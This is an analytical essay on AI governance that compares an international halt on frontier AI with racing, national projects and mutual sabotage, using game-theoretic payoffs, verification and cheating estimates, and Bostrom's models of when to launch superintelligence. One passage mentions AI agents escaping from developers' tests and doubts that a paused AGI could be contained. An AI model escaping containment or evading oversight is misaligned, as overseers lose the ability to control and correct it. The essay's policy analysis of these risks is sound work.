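It is probably easier to measure how well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models than how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers could take methods developed to detect deception in one generation of models and test them on the next. If most of them fail, the case for spending a year on safety research before going further becomes much weaker.

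## An international halt compared with a race, a national project or sabotage

Gan's comparison of domestic rules treats competition from China as a deadline. An agreement with China to halt development could remove that deadline, since neither country could overtake the other while both had stopped. An official considering such a treaty also has to compare it with a race between governments, a national project to win that race, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's laboratories.

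### Three proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built soon to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so developers could no longer train even some models that the public already has, though people could keep using existing models.

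To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Countries that refused to join would face export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects. The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues want it to be worldwide because they expect that during a US–China pause without global enforcement, another developer would catch up in only a couple of years.

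The AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" would stop development much later. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power and makes its research transparent, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

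In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year "hardwired" pause. Chipmakers would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Owners would gradually retire the old chips. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a few governments could control the chip supply, because one Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and one German company makes their mirrors. The English version, Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" that would keep some training chips.

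The MIRI draft gives up the most benefits because it sets the limit below today's frontier. Plan A gives up the fewest, but developers first have to build AI at the level of top human experts safely. Someone who thinks the main danger comes before that level would find Plan A too late, however well the inspections worked.

### Four futures

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous development, and eventually use it. In the second, the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In the third, private companies continue much as they do now, under light regulation. In the fourth, mutual sabotage, each country holds back because rivals threaten to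 wreck any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher grade the risks as follows.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

This list leaves out many alternatives. Scher and colleagues themselves mention strict domestic licensing and a joint international project. Dario Amodei has proposed agreements of increasing difficulty, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Under his proposal, governments might begin by banning a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then agree to test models before release, and perhaps later set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. In November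 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to cross shared capability limits until they can monitor their models better, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

The first row also combines a government's decision to build an off switch with its decision to use it. People who oppose a halt today may still want the ability to call one. Anthropic, which continues to train frontier models, said in June that the world should have the option of a temporary pause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026).

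Washington can't choose a halt or a stable standoff alone, since both depend partly on Beijing. Barnett and Scher also doubt that light regulation can last, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters to their armies and economies. If they are right, the no-action forecast is light regulation followed by a national project or mutual sabotage. An opponent who compares the halt with today's market would then be using a status quo baseline instead of that forecast.

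### The same standard for each option

Barnett and Scher seem to grade the halt as if it works. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback but don't rate any of the four risks higher because of it. They judge the national project more harshly, counting the chances that it loses its lead, provokes a war, builds a misaligned system or ends in a seizure of power.

The difference is clearest in the column for war. Mutual sabotage gets a high grade because countries might attack each other's projects, yet the MIRI treaty also provides for disrupting the projects of countries that defy it. If every major power joins willingly, the coalition may never need that threat, and a low grade for the halt is reasonable. If one refuses, the coalition faces much the same choice as a country under mutual sabotage. A fairer comparison would grade the attempt to reach a halt, including the chances that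 talks fail, that a member cheats and that a large country stays out.

Critics of a halt also switch baselines. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. A writer at the American Enterprise Institute replied that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Even if that is true, it is an argument against one country stopping alone. To reject a joint ban on those grounds, the critic also has to argue that China would refuse to sign or would cheat.

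The baseline therefore includes forecasts of China's conduct. An American official needs separate estimates of what China would do if the United States raced, if it stopped alone, and if it signed a treaty with inspections. China's race for superintelligence today is evidence about the first case, but it is weaker evidence about the third, in which Chinese officials could check that the Americans had stopped.

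### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Carlsmith uses an example to show how much those forecasts matter. Suppose you think the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you have a reason to rush too, because finishing first lowers the risk and gives your side more influence over what follows. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

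Carlsmith doesn't assign numbers to the possible outcomes, but doing so makes the choice clearer. Let survival be worth 1 in a world led by your country and 0.5 in one led by the rival, and let extinction be worth 0. If neither rushes, the surviving world is worth 0.75, halfway between the two. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Your expected payoff in each case is the value of the surviving world multiplied by the chance of survival.

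| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Your best choice is to do whatever the rival does. If the rival sees the game the same way, this is a stag hunt, in which both holding back and both rushing are stable outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither rushed.

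With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if you think the chance that the rival will also hold back is above about 46%. For someone who cared only about extinction, the threshold would be 11%. Two officials who agree on every risk in the example, and who both put the chance of Chinese restraint at 30%, can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one cares more about who wins.

The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a country sees a rival-led world as almost worthless (below about 0.11), because rushing alone is then better than mutual restraint. The same happens if the danger seems smaller. If all three risks were a tenth as high, at 5%, 6% and 1%, rushing alone would be worth 0.95 and mutual restraint about 0.74, even with the original value of 0.5 for a rival-led world. A government that sees no danger gains nothing from mutual restraint, so it may not want an agreement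 even if everyone would keep it. Persuading such a government of the risk has to come before building trust.

Cooperation can also be easier than in a stag hunt. If two rushed projects could fail independently and together carried an 80% risk, rushing against a rushing rival would be worth only 0.15, less than the 0.20 from holding back. Each side would then do best by holding back, whatever the other did.

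Carlsmith warns that in a stag hunt, predicting that a rival will race can help cause it to race. But if one side faces a prisoner's dilemma, it gains by racing even if the other halts, so expressing confidence in cooperation won't help. This is why the proposals all depend on inspections.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out how bad a catastrophe has to seem before a moratorium serves each country's own interest. In their model, two countries each choose to pause or race. Racing makes a country faster, but a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. They base the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

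They measure the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. A harm of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. A safe defeat in which the winner takes everything counts as zero. The other inputs are the size of one country's lead, the winner's advantage, and uncertainty about whether the more capable country will win. For two equal countries, their formulas give these thresholds.

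| Assumptions | Cost at which a country pauses if its rival does | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both countries race. Above the higher one, both pause even without an agreement. Between the thresholds, they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of trust. Agreements to share the benefits of AI could help here, because they reduce the winner's advantage and so lower both thresholds.

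When one country is ahead, the country behind is less willing to agree to a pause. Take the assumptions in the table's first row, with a leader whose advantage is about a third larger than the speed a country gains by racing. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4, but the follower pauses alongside it only if the harm exceeds about 3.6. If the harm is 2, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. American opponents of a pause fear this outcome, and telling them that a pause is in America's own interest does not address that fear.

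The model's assumptions favor a moratorium. In it, pausing removes all risk of losing control, and a country that pauses can still win, so two pausing countries are sure to get a safe superintelligence eventually. Such a pause is closer to an ideal alternative than to a halt that might last decades and then collapse. The assumed 15% risk from racing is also higher than many officials would accept. At 5%, the lower threshold in the first row rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

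Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of a catastrophe is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is good evidence that researchers and the public are worried, but weaker evidence about the leaders who would decide, such as President Trump, who still opposed broad restrictions in November 2026.

### How long a joint pause could last

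Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a prisoner's dilemma to work out how much inspection would keep two countries from cheating on a pause. Each country values survival at 1 and control of the future at another 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. After deductions for development and waiting, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival does not respond, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances.

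If inspectors catch a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheater gets only the race payoff of 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to lower the average payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as complying. Deterrence therefore takes less inspection than it might seem, but at that detection rate 68% of any secret advances attempted would still succeed. A government that wanted to be nearly sure of stopping an advance would need far more inspection.

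Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so the time available to respond shrinks. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the halted leader. It would need 8.6 months after one year of pause and 5.7 months after two years. As this time shrinks, inspectors must work more intensively to catch the follower in time, and eventually inspections cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. In the main example, that happens nearly 19 months into the pause, when the follower would need less than 6.9 months to catch up.

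| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep cooperating |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never start |

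Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, longer than any of these. But Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection for illustration, so the dates can't show that Plan A would fail. The mechanism matters more than the dates, and it suggests an advantage of the hardwired pause. If factories stop making training chips and owners retire the old ones, a cheater's computing power doesn't grow each year, though better algorithms could still shorten the time the cheater needs.

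More danger doesn't always make an agreement easier. When Gan uses risks closer to the AI Futures Project's figures, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after discovering a breach. Its threat to restart isn't credible until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the countries gain so little from cooperating that they stop cooperating almost immediately.

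How much a pause achieves depends on what happens after it ends. A two-year joint pause lowers the risk from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish developing its AI can protect the world from the other's. If the second country's development remains dangerous until it finishes too, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 79%. Treaty terms on how countries restart could therefore matter as much as the pause.

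### Cheating

Anthropic wrote in June that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever kept going while others stopped could inherit the lead. But William Fithian, one of the researchers behind the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that it would be very hard to cheat at the necessary scale. Training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips, and he said that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

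Both could be right at different times. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a halted leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. After ten years, or 15 halvings, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about three. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because researchers need chips for experiments. If each halving took two years, the run would still need about 3,000 chips after ten years, and inspectors would have a much better chance of finding them.

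A long halt therefore also has to restrict research, which is harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses automated filters that check whether people are using AI models for forbidden research. These filters work only on monitored chips, and running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost every relevant cluster to be confident. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous development for at least a few years, but he is much less sure about decades.

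### Power, war and a lost lead

The surveillance needed to find every secret research project is one of the main harms of a long halt. Carlsmith finds such surveillance much more frightening than controls on chips. He also worries that one country, or a single international project, would both decide who may build advanced AI and control the AI itself. National aviation regulators avoid this problem because they can approve aircraft without building any, but no neutral body has that role between rival powers. Splitting oversight among several bodies and setting an expiry date would reduce the danger. A US national project would also concentrate power.

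Enforcement could also lead to war. Carlsmith expects that a treaty may need the threat of cyberattacks or physical strikes in case a member expels the inspectors. Countries might build approved data centres where others could easily destroy them. That could increase trust between governments that expect the treaty to last, but it would be dangerous if one of them decided to leave.

Authoritarian states could gain from a halt in two ways. First, a halt would preserve the American lead if every state complied, but those that cheated could catch up while the United States kept to the agreement. Second, when development restarts, an international body can't judge whether the next American model is safe without learning how it works, and some of its staff might pass the methods to China. A treaty without any process for restarting would avoid this leak, but it would have no orderly way to end.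 Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead, and consider this better than racing.

The treaty might also collapse, releasing the compute overhang built up during the halt. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, uses the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a model. The agreement's designers tried to lengthen breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build what the deal forbids after abandoning it. The post argues that the agreement failed for political reasons largely unrelated to this design. Even if so, a forecast has to include political failure, whatever its cause. A treaty should therefore leave its members with a long breakout time even after it ends. The hardwired pause does this better than a treaty that lets training chips accumulate, because a country that left would first have to obtain new chips.

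How much these harms matter depends on how dangerous the race is. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction averages about 55% if both countries rush and is 10% if a halt holds. The halt would then be worthwhile even if it brought a 30% chance of something as bad as extinction. If the risks were a tenth as high, the halt would lower them by only 4.5 percentage points, and a 5% chance of permanent tyranny would cancel out that benefit. Lives lost during the delay would also count against the halt.

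### Whether rivals have held back before

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article, argues that a treaty to pause AI would fail because the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did. The world had five recognised nuclear powers when countries ratified that treaty, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. The article attributes other countries' restraint more to American protection of allies than to the treaty.

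Comparing nine nuclear powers with five uses the status quo as the baseline. Judging the treaty requires an estimate of how many countries would have the bomb without it. The article suggests that several allies could have built one and chose not to, so restraint was feasible even if the treaty wasn't the main cause. The better objection is that the nuclear powers mostly asked others not to build weapons they themselves kept, whereas an AI halt would require those in the lead to stop.

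Gan points to two closer precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons, and under the Montreal Protocol nearly every country phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In both cases the parties could check compliance. Neither is a close match, since the superpowers already had enough weapons to deter each other and the chemical industry could develop substitutes. According to research Gan cites, arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. AI inspections would have this problem if they revealed algorithms.

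Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering, with the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The article suggests that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. This is a good argument against relying on companies' promises, but a weaker one against a treaty, since governments can compel companies to stop.

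The record doesn't provide a single success rate for AI, but it suggests that restraint is more likely when governments can verify it, few countries have to agree, and each prefers mutual restraint to a race. Only the second condition clearly holds for an AI halt, because few countries are near the frontier. The tools for verification are still in development, and whether the American and Chinese governments would prefer mutual restraint depends on how dangerous they think the race is.

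Political will may also change quickly. Scher and colleagues concede that it doesn't yet exist for their treaty, but Democrats won sweeping victories in the American midterm elections of November 2026, and The Straits Times expects new efforts to regulate AI. Governments that doubt each other can also start with an agreement in which a breach would do them little harm, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They can then revise their forecasts of each other based on how well it holds. MIRI's draft also includes a staged route to the full halt.

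## Waiting for superintelligence compared with ordinary death rates and other catastrophes

Even an international halt that every country obeyed could lead to more deaths by delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs these deaths against the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. It concludes that people now alive should often accept a high risk rather than wait many years.

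### Surgery or Russian roulette

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise be fatal. Both analogies involve a serious chance of sudden death, but they have different baselines, because refusing to play roulette is safe and refusing the surgery means dying of the disease.

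For an individual, the surgery baseline is the realistic one. It fits humanity less well, because new people are born as others die, and humanity can continue until some catastrophe ends it. Bostrom takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, counting only the interests of people now alive. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which would also count people who might live later, for future work. He says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

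His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that if the launch succeeds, new medicine permanently lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the chance of success multiplied by 1,400 exceeds 40, which is the case when the risk of failure is below 97%.

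That figure compares building superintelligence with never building it, a choice few people are considering. As Bostrom notes, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban of unlimited length, seem to favour building it eventually. The realistic alternative to launching now is launching later, and most of the paper is about how long to wait.

### When a year's wait pays

Suppose the risk of catastrophe at launch is *p*, and a fraction *m* of the population dies each year. If developers launch now, a person alive today has a 1 − *p* chance of benefiting. If they wait a year while safety research lowers the risk by *d*, the person has to survive both the year and the launch, so the chance becomes (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*). Waiting is better when

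*d* > *m*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *m*)

Since *m* is small, this is almost the same as *d* > *m*(1 − *p*). Someone who dies during the year loses only a chance of rescue, which is why *m* is multiplied by 1 − *p*.

Carlsmith puts *m*, the annual death rate, at 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. If *p*, the risk that the launch kills everyone, is 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers that risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. Launching a year sooner would save 80% of the 60 million on average, or 48 million people, and lowering the risk by 0.6 points would save the same number. If the risk is 80%, the threshold falls to 0.15 points, so a smaller safety gain justifies delaying a more dangerous launch.

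This simple condition leaves out the value of the extra year of ordinary life. Including it, as Bostrom's equations do, lowers the threshold by the annual death rate after a successful launch, which is only 0.07 percentage points if life expectancy is 1,400 years. The condition also covers only one year of waiting. If safety research achieves nothing for two years and then has a breakthrough, a three-year wait may be worthwhile even though the first year doesn't meet the condition.

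Death rates also vary widely between people. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year gains from waiting only if it lowers the risk from superintelligence by about eight percentage points, while a healthy 20-year-old needs almost no reduction. Bostrom accepts that the old and sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour launching sooner.

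### How long Bostrom's models say to wait

In the simplest timing model, 2.5% of people die each year until superintelligence is launched, and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
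|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is enough when safety research is very fast, because the danger soon shrinks. If research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. For example, if a 50% risk falls by 1% of its value each year, the first year of waiting removes only half a percentage point, less than the roughly 1.2 points needed to justify the delay. The longest waits are justified when the initial risk is high and research makes steady progress at a moderate pace.

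Bostrom then discounts future years by 3% a year, so that distant benefits count for less. This moves the best launch date in the 20% case with 10% progress from eight months away to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is twice as good, the best date moves earlier again. He also allows for people valuing extra years less when they already expect many. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, although their average remaining years would be the same as if they refused.

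With all three refinements, the best wait in that 20% case is 1.1 years. At an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is 8.4 years, and launching then still carries a 21% risk of killing everyone. If safety research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best wait falls to 4.4 years and the risk at launch is 48%.

### Fast to capability, then a short pause

Bostrom advises developers to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly, then hold it back for a while before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can study the actual system they are worried about, and to slow down again after they have solved the easier problems.

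In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, research removes the remaining risk at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% after that. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years after AGI arrives.

Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk. After five years of ordinary progress, the best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, and developers launch at a risk of about 20%. If they could reach AGI immediately, the best choice in the model is to pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at about 26%, because the benefit of launching five years sooner outweighs the six extra percentage points of risk.

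That recommendation depends heavily on the annual death rate. Bostrom gets 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average. Carlsmith thinks this is significantly too high, though he says he hasn't fully worked out why it differs from the current rate of 0.75%. Much of the gap comes from treating deaths as evenly spread over time. A rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths next year, over three times the real number. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so 2.5% is less misleading for a delay of decades, but 0.75% is better for a delay of a few years.

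The next table shows the chance that someone alive today survives until the launch and then through it. It leaves out discounting and the other refinements.

| Route | Risk at launch | Chance of benefiting, 2.5% death rate | Chance of benefiting, 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach AGI now, pause 1.3 years | 26% | 72% | 73% |
| Reach AGI in five years, pause 1.3 years | 20% | 68% | 76% |

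With the lower death rate, the slower route is better even for people who care only about their own survival, and it remains better when the calculation includes Bostrom's discounting, quality of life and risk aversion. The case for pausing after reaching AGI still holds, but the best pause is longer. Without those refinements, a death rate of 0.75% lengthens the best pause on the slower route from 1.3 years to 6.3, which lowers the risk at launch to about 16%.

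The burst of safety progress is a guess, like Gan's figure for the productivity of safety research. Developing AGI quickly and pausing before deployment also assumes that developers can contain the AGI during the pause. Agents much weaker than the system Bostrom has in mind escaped from OpenAI's tests in 2026. Finally, someone has to be able to pause at the critical moment. Bostrom likes the idea of a front-runner using its lead to pause, but he acknowledges that leads are now only a few months, too short for a pause of 1.3 years.

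In another model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and must rely on tests. A test fails with a probability equal to the current risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. These crude tests still help because developers can launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. A pause that ends when the evidence is good enough therefore does better than a fixed-length pause, if decision-makers act on the test results.

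### Counting humanity instead of the people now alive

By contrast, Bostrom's early paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took the impersonal perspective and argued that even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk, the risk of extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's future. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, one extra percentage point of survival is worth as much as 10 million years of that future, so the loss from a ten-year delay is tiny in comparison.

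The two papers are compatible because they address different questions. On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths during a delay are still bad, but they are small compared with the loss of all later generations. The main reason to hurry is then the risk that another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation before superintelligence can help prevent it.

Carlsmith puts this background risk at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century without AI. In the basic condition, this 0.1% replaces the death rate. If the AI risk is 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers that risk by more than 0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points when only the deaths of individuals count. The 0.08-point threshold applies if superintelligence would remove the background risk entirely. If it would remove only half, the threshold falls to 0.04 points. Carlsmith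 expects the years after a safe launch to remain dangerous in other ways, which lowers the threshold further.

The threshold is so low that he expects several years of idealised restraint to be worthwhile. He is less confident about decades because the easy improvements come first.

The same reasoning also limits how long a pause should last. Some advocates want restraint even if the risk is 1% or less, or until there is something like a formal proof of safety. If research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year and the background risk is 0.1%, waiting stops being worthwhile once the AI risk falls to about 0.9%. At 0.5%, another year would remove only 0.05 points of AI risk and add almost 0.1 points of other risk. Bostrom worries that people might keep postponing anyway, because whoever is in charge when the date arrives will also find reasons to wait a little longer.

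### Lingering at a dangerous level of technology

The background risk may not stay at 0.1%. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later revised with the economist Philip Trammell, argues that slow progress can be more dangerous than fast progress. As Bostrom summarises the 2020 paper, the world may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth can raise the danger in the short run but improve the chance of long-run survival by ending this period sooner.

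Suppose it takes 40 years to get from dangerous technology to good defences, with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 18%. If growth were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 20 years, and the total would be lower unless the yearly risk more than doubled. At 0.7% a year, for example, the total would be about 13%.

The risk of other catastrophes during a pause is a strong argument against pausing at a dangerous stage, for example when AI lets many people design pathogens and defences have not caught up. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. If the background risk from other catastrophes is 1% a year, humanity's chance of survival is highest with a wait of about eight years. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best wait is 29 years.

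But the argument works only for state risk, which builds up over time. Rushing does not reduce step risk, which comes from the advance itself, and Bostrom and Carlsmith are mainly concerned with the step to superintelligence. A pause on frontier AI also need not stop other progress, since vaccine factories, disease monitoring and ordinary economic growth can continue.

### How far each objection changes the answer

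Most objections to Bostrom's argument amount to changing a particular number in his model. The next table uses the simplest timing model, starts from the 20% case with research removing a tenth of the risk each year, and changes one assumption at a time. Each wait after the first comes from putting the changed assumption into the equations.

| Assumption | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's original assumptions | 8 months |
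| People die at 0.75% a year before launch | 11.4 years |
| Medicine or weaker AI halves the 2.5% death rate before launch | 6.6 years |
| Success gives people 60 years of life, not 1,400 | 10.8 years |
| People value the 1,400 years only as much as 80 ordinary years | 7 years |
| Humanity's survival matters as much as the long lives of everyone now alive | 6.6 years |
| Only humanity's survival matters | 29 years |

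The last two rows use Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% for the yearly risk to humanity. The 11.4 years in the second row is probably a little high, because people now alive would die at a rising rate over that time. Even so, changing any one of these assumptions lengthens the wait from months to years.

Critics of Bostrom's calculation most often complain that it neglects future generations, which Carlsmith calls a "morally glaring omission". In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician strongly influenced by Bostrom's earlier work, objects that Bostrom published the calculation that favours haste while leaving the one that counts future generations for a future that may never come. He fears that policymakers will take the results literally despite the disclaimers.

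Bostrom's defence is that he states his perspective openly and that a person-affecting view may be one part of a reasonable morality. That justifies doing the calculation, but not using it alone to set policy. In the table, giving humanity's survival the same weight as everyone's extended life makes the wait almost ten times longer, so reaching a different answer doesn't require ignoring the living.

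Häggström also argues that Bostrom's model measures how long and how well people live, when it ought to consider their preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Carlsmith similarly argues that if the model described people's interests correctly, they should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and they clearly aren't.

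Bostrom could answer that people have never had a realistic offer of centuries of healthy life, so we can infer little from their present indifference. He suspects that the view that a life is "full" at about 70 reflects the illness and loneliness of old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but weaker evidence about how much they would value the thousandth year or what risk to their grandchildren they would accept for it.

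The paper considers concern for relatives. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of the young, but the young may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents, and Bostrom thinks the two roughly cancel out. This applies only to relatives who are already alive, and no similar preference offsets a wish for humanity to continue.

Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. In the surgery analogy, the patient decides whether to accept the risk, but with superintelligence a few companies or governments would decide for 8 billion people, many of whom would refuse.

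One reply to the consent objection is that people dying of old age have not consented to a delay. But a launch is somewhat different because it would expose people to a new danger that someone else created. Unlike the other objections, requiring consent adds a condition that developers must meet before launch, without changing the best waiting time. A majority might never agree, or might agree before the model's best launch date.

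A pause on frontier AI would not stop medical research, and it could still let researchers use existing or specialised AI. The best feasible alternative to launching superintelligence early may therefore be a delay during which death rates fall. Bostrom recognises that effective anti-ageing treatment would push the best launch date back considerably. If ageing were about to slow by 90%, he says, a 50-year wait might involve no more deaths than a ten-year wait does now.

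He doubts this will happen soon, because new treatments need long trials and take years to reach most of the world. He also thinks AI just short of AGI is more likely to raise death rates, through new weapons or war, than to cut them quickly. In the five-year scenario with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate drops to that of healthy 20-year-olds when AGI becomes available. If the death rate doubles instead, the best pause stays at 1.3 years.

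Carlsmith considers another route, freezing the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them. Even if everyone signed up and revival had a 50% chance of working, this would only halve the effective death rate, and he thinks the real chance is well below 50%. He also thinks narrower and safer AI tools might deliver many of the benefits of superintelligence, but he expects people to have to give up more than supporters of this approach suggest.

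Superintelligence might not end ageing. The body may have too many ways of failing, or the treatments may work only in people who start them young. Bostrom includes a version in which success adds 20 years instead of 1,360 to the average remaining life. Then the highest risk worth taking to launch now rather than never falls from 97% to 33%, and the best wait in the table rises to almost 11 years. If life after success were also twice as good as life now, the limit would be 67% and the best wait a little over four years.

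Waiting to launch superintelligence can delay cures even if the medical trials that follow are slow. If a cure takes ten years to develop with superintelligence, launching a year later delays the cure by a year, and the people who die during the extra year miss it. Waiting would not cause these deaths only if something other than superintelligence determined when the cure arrived.
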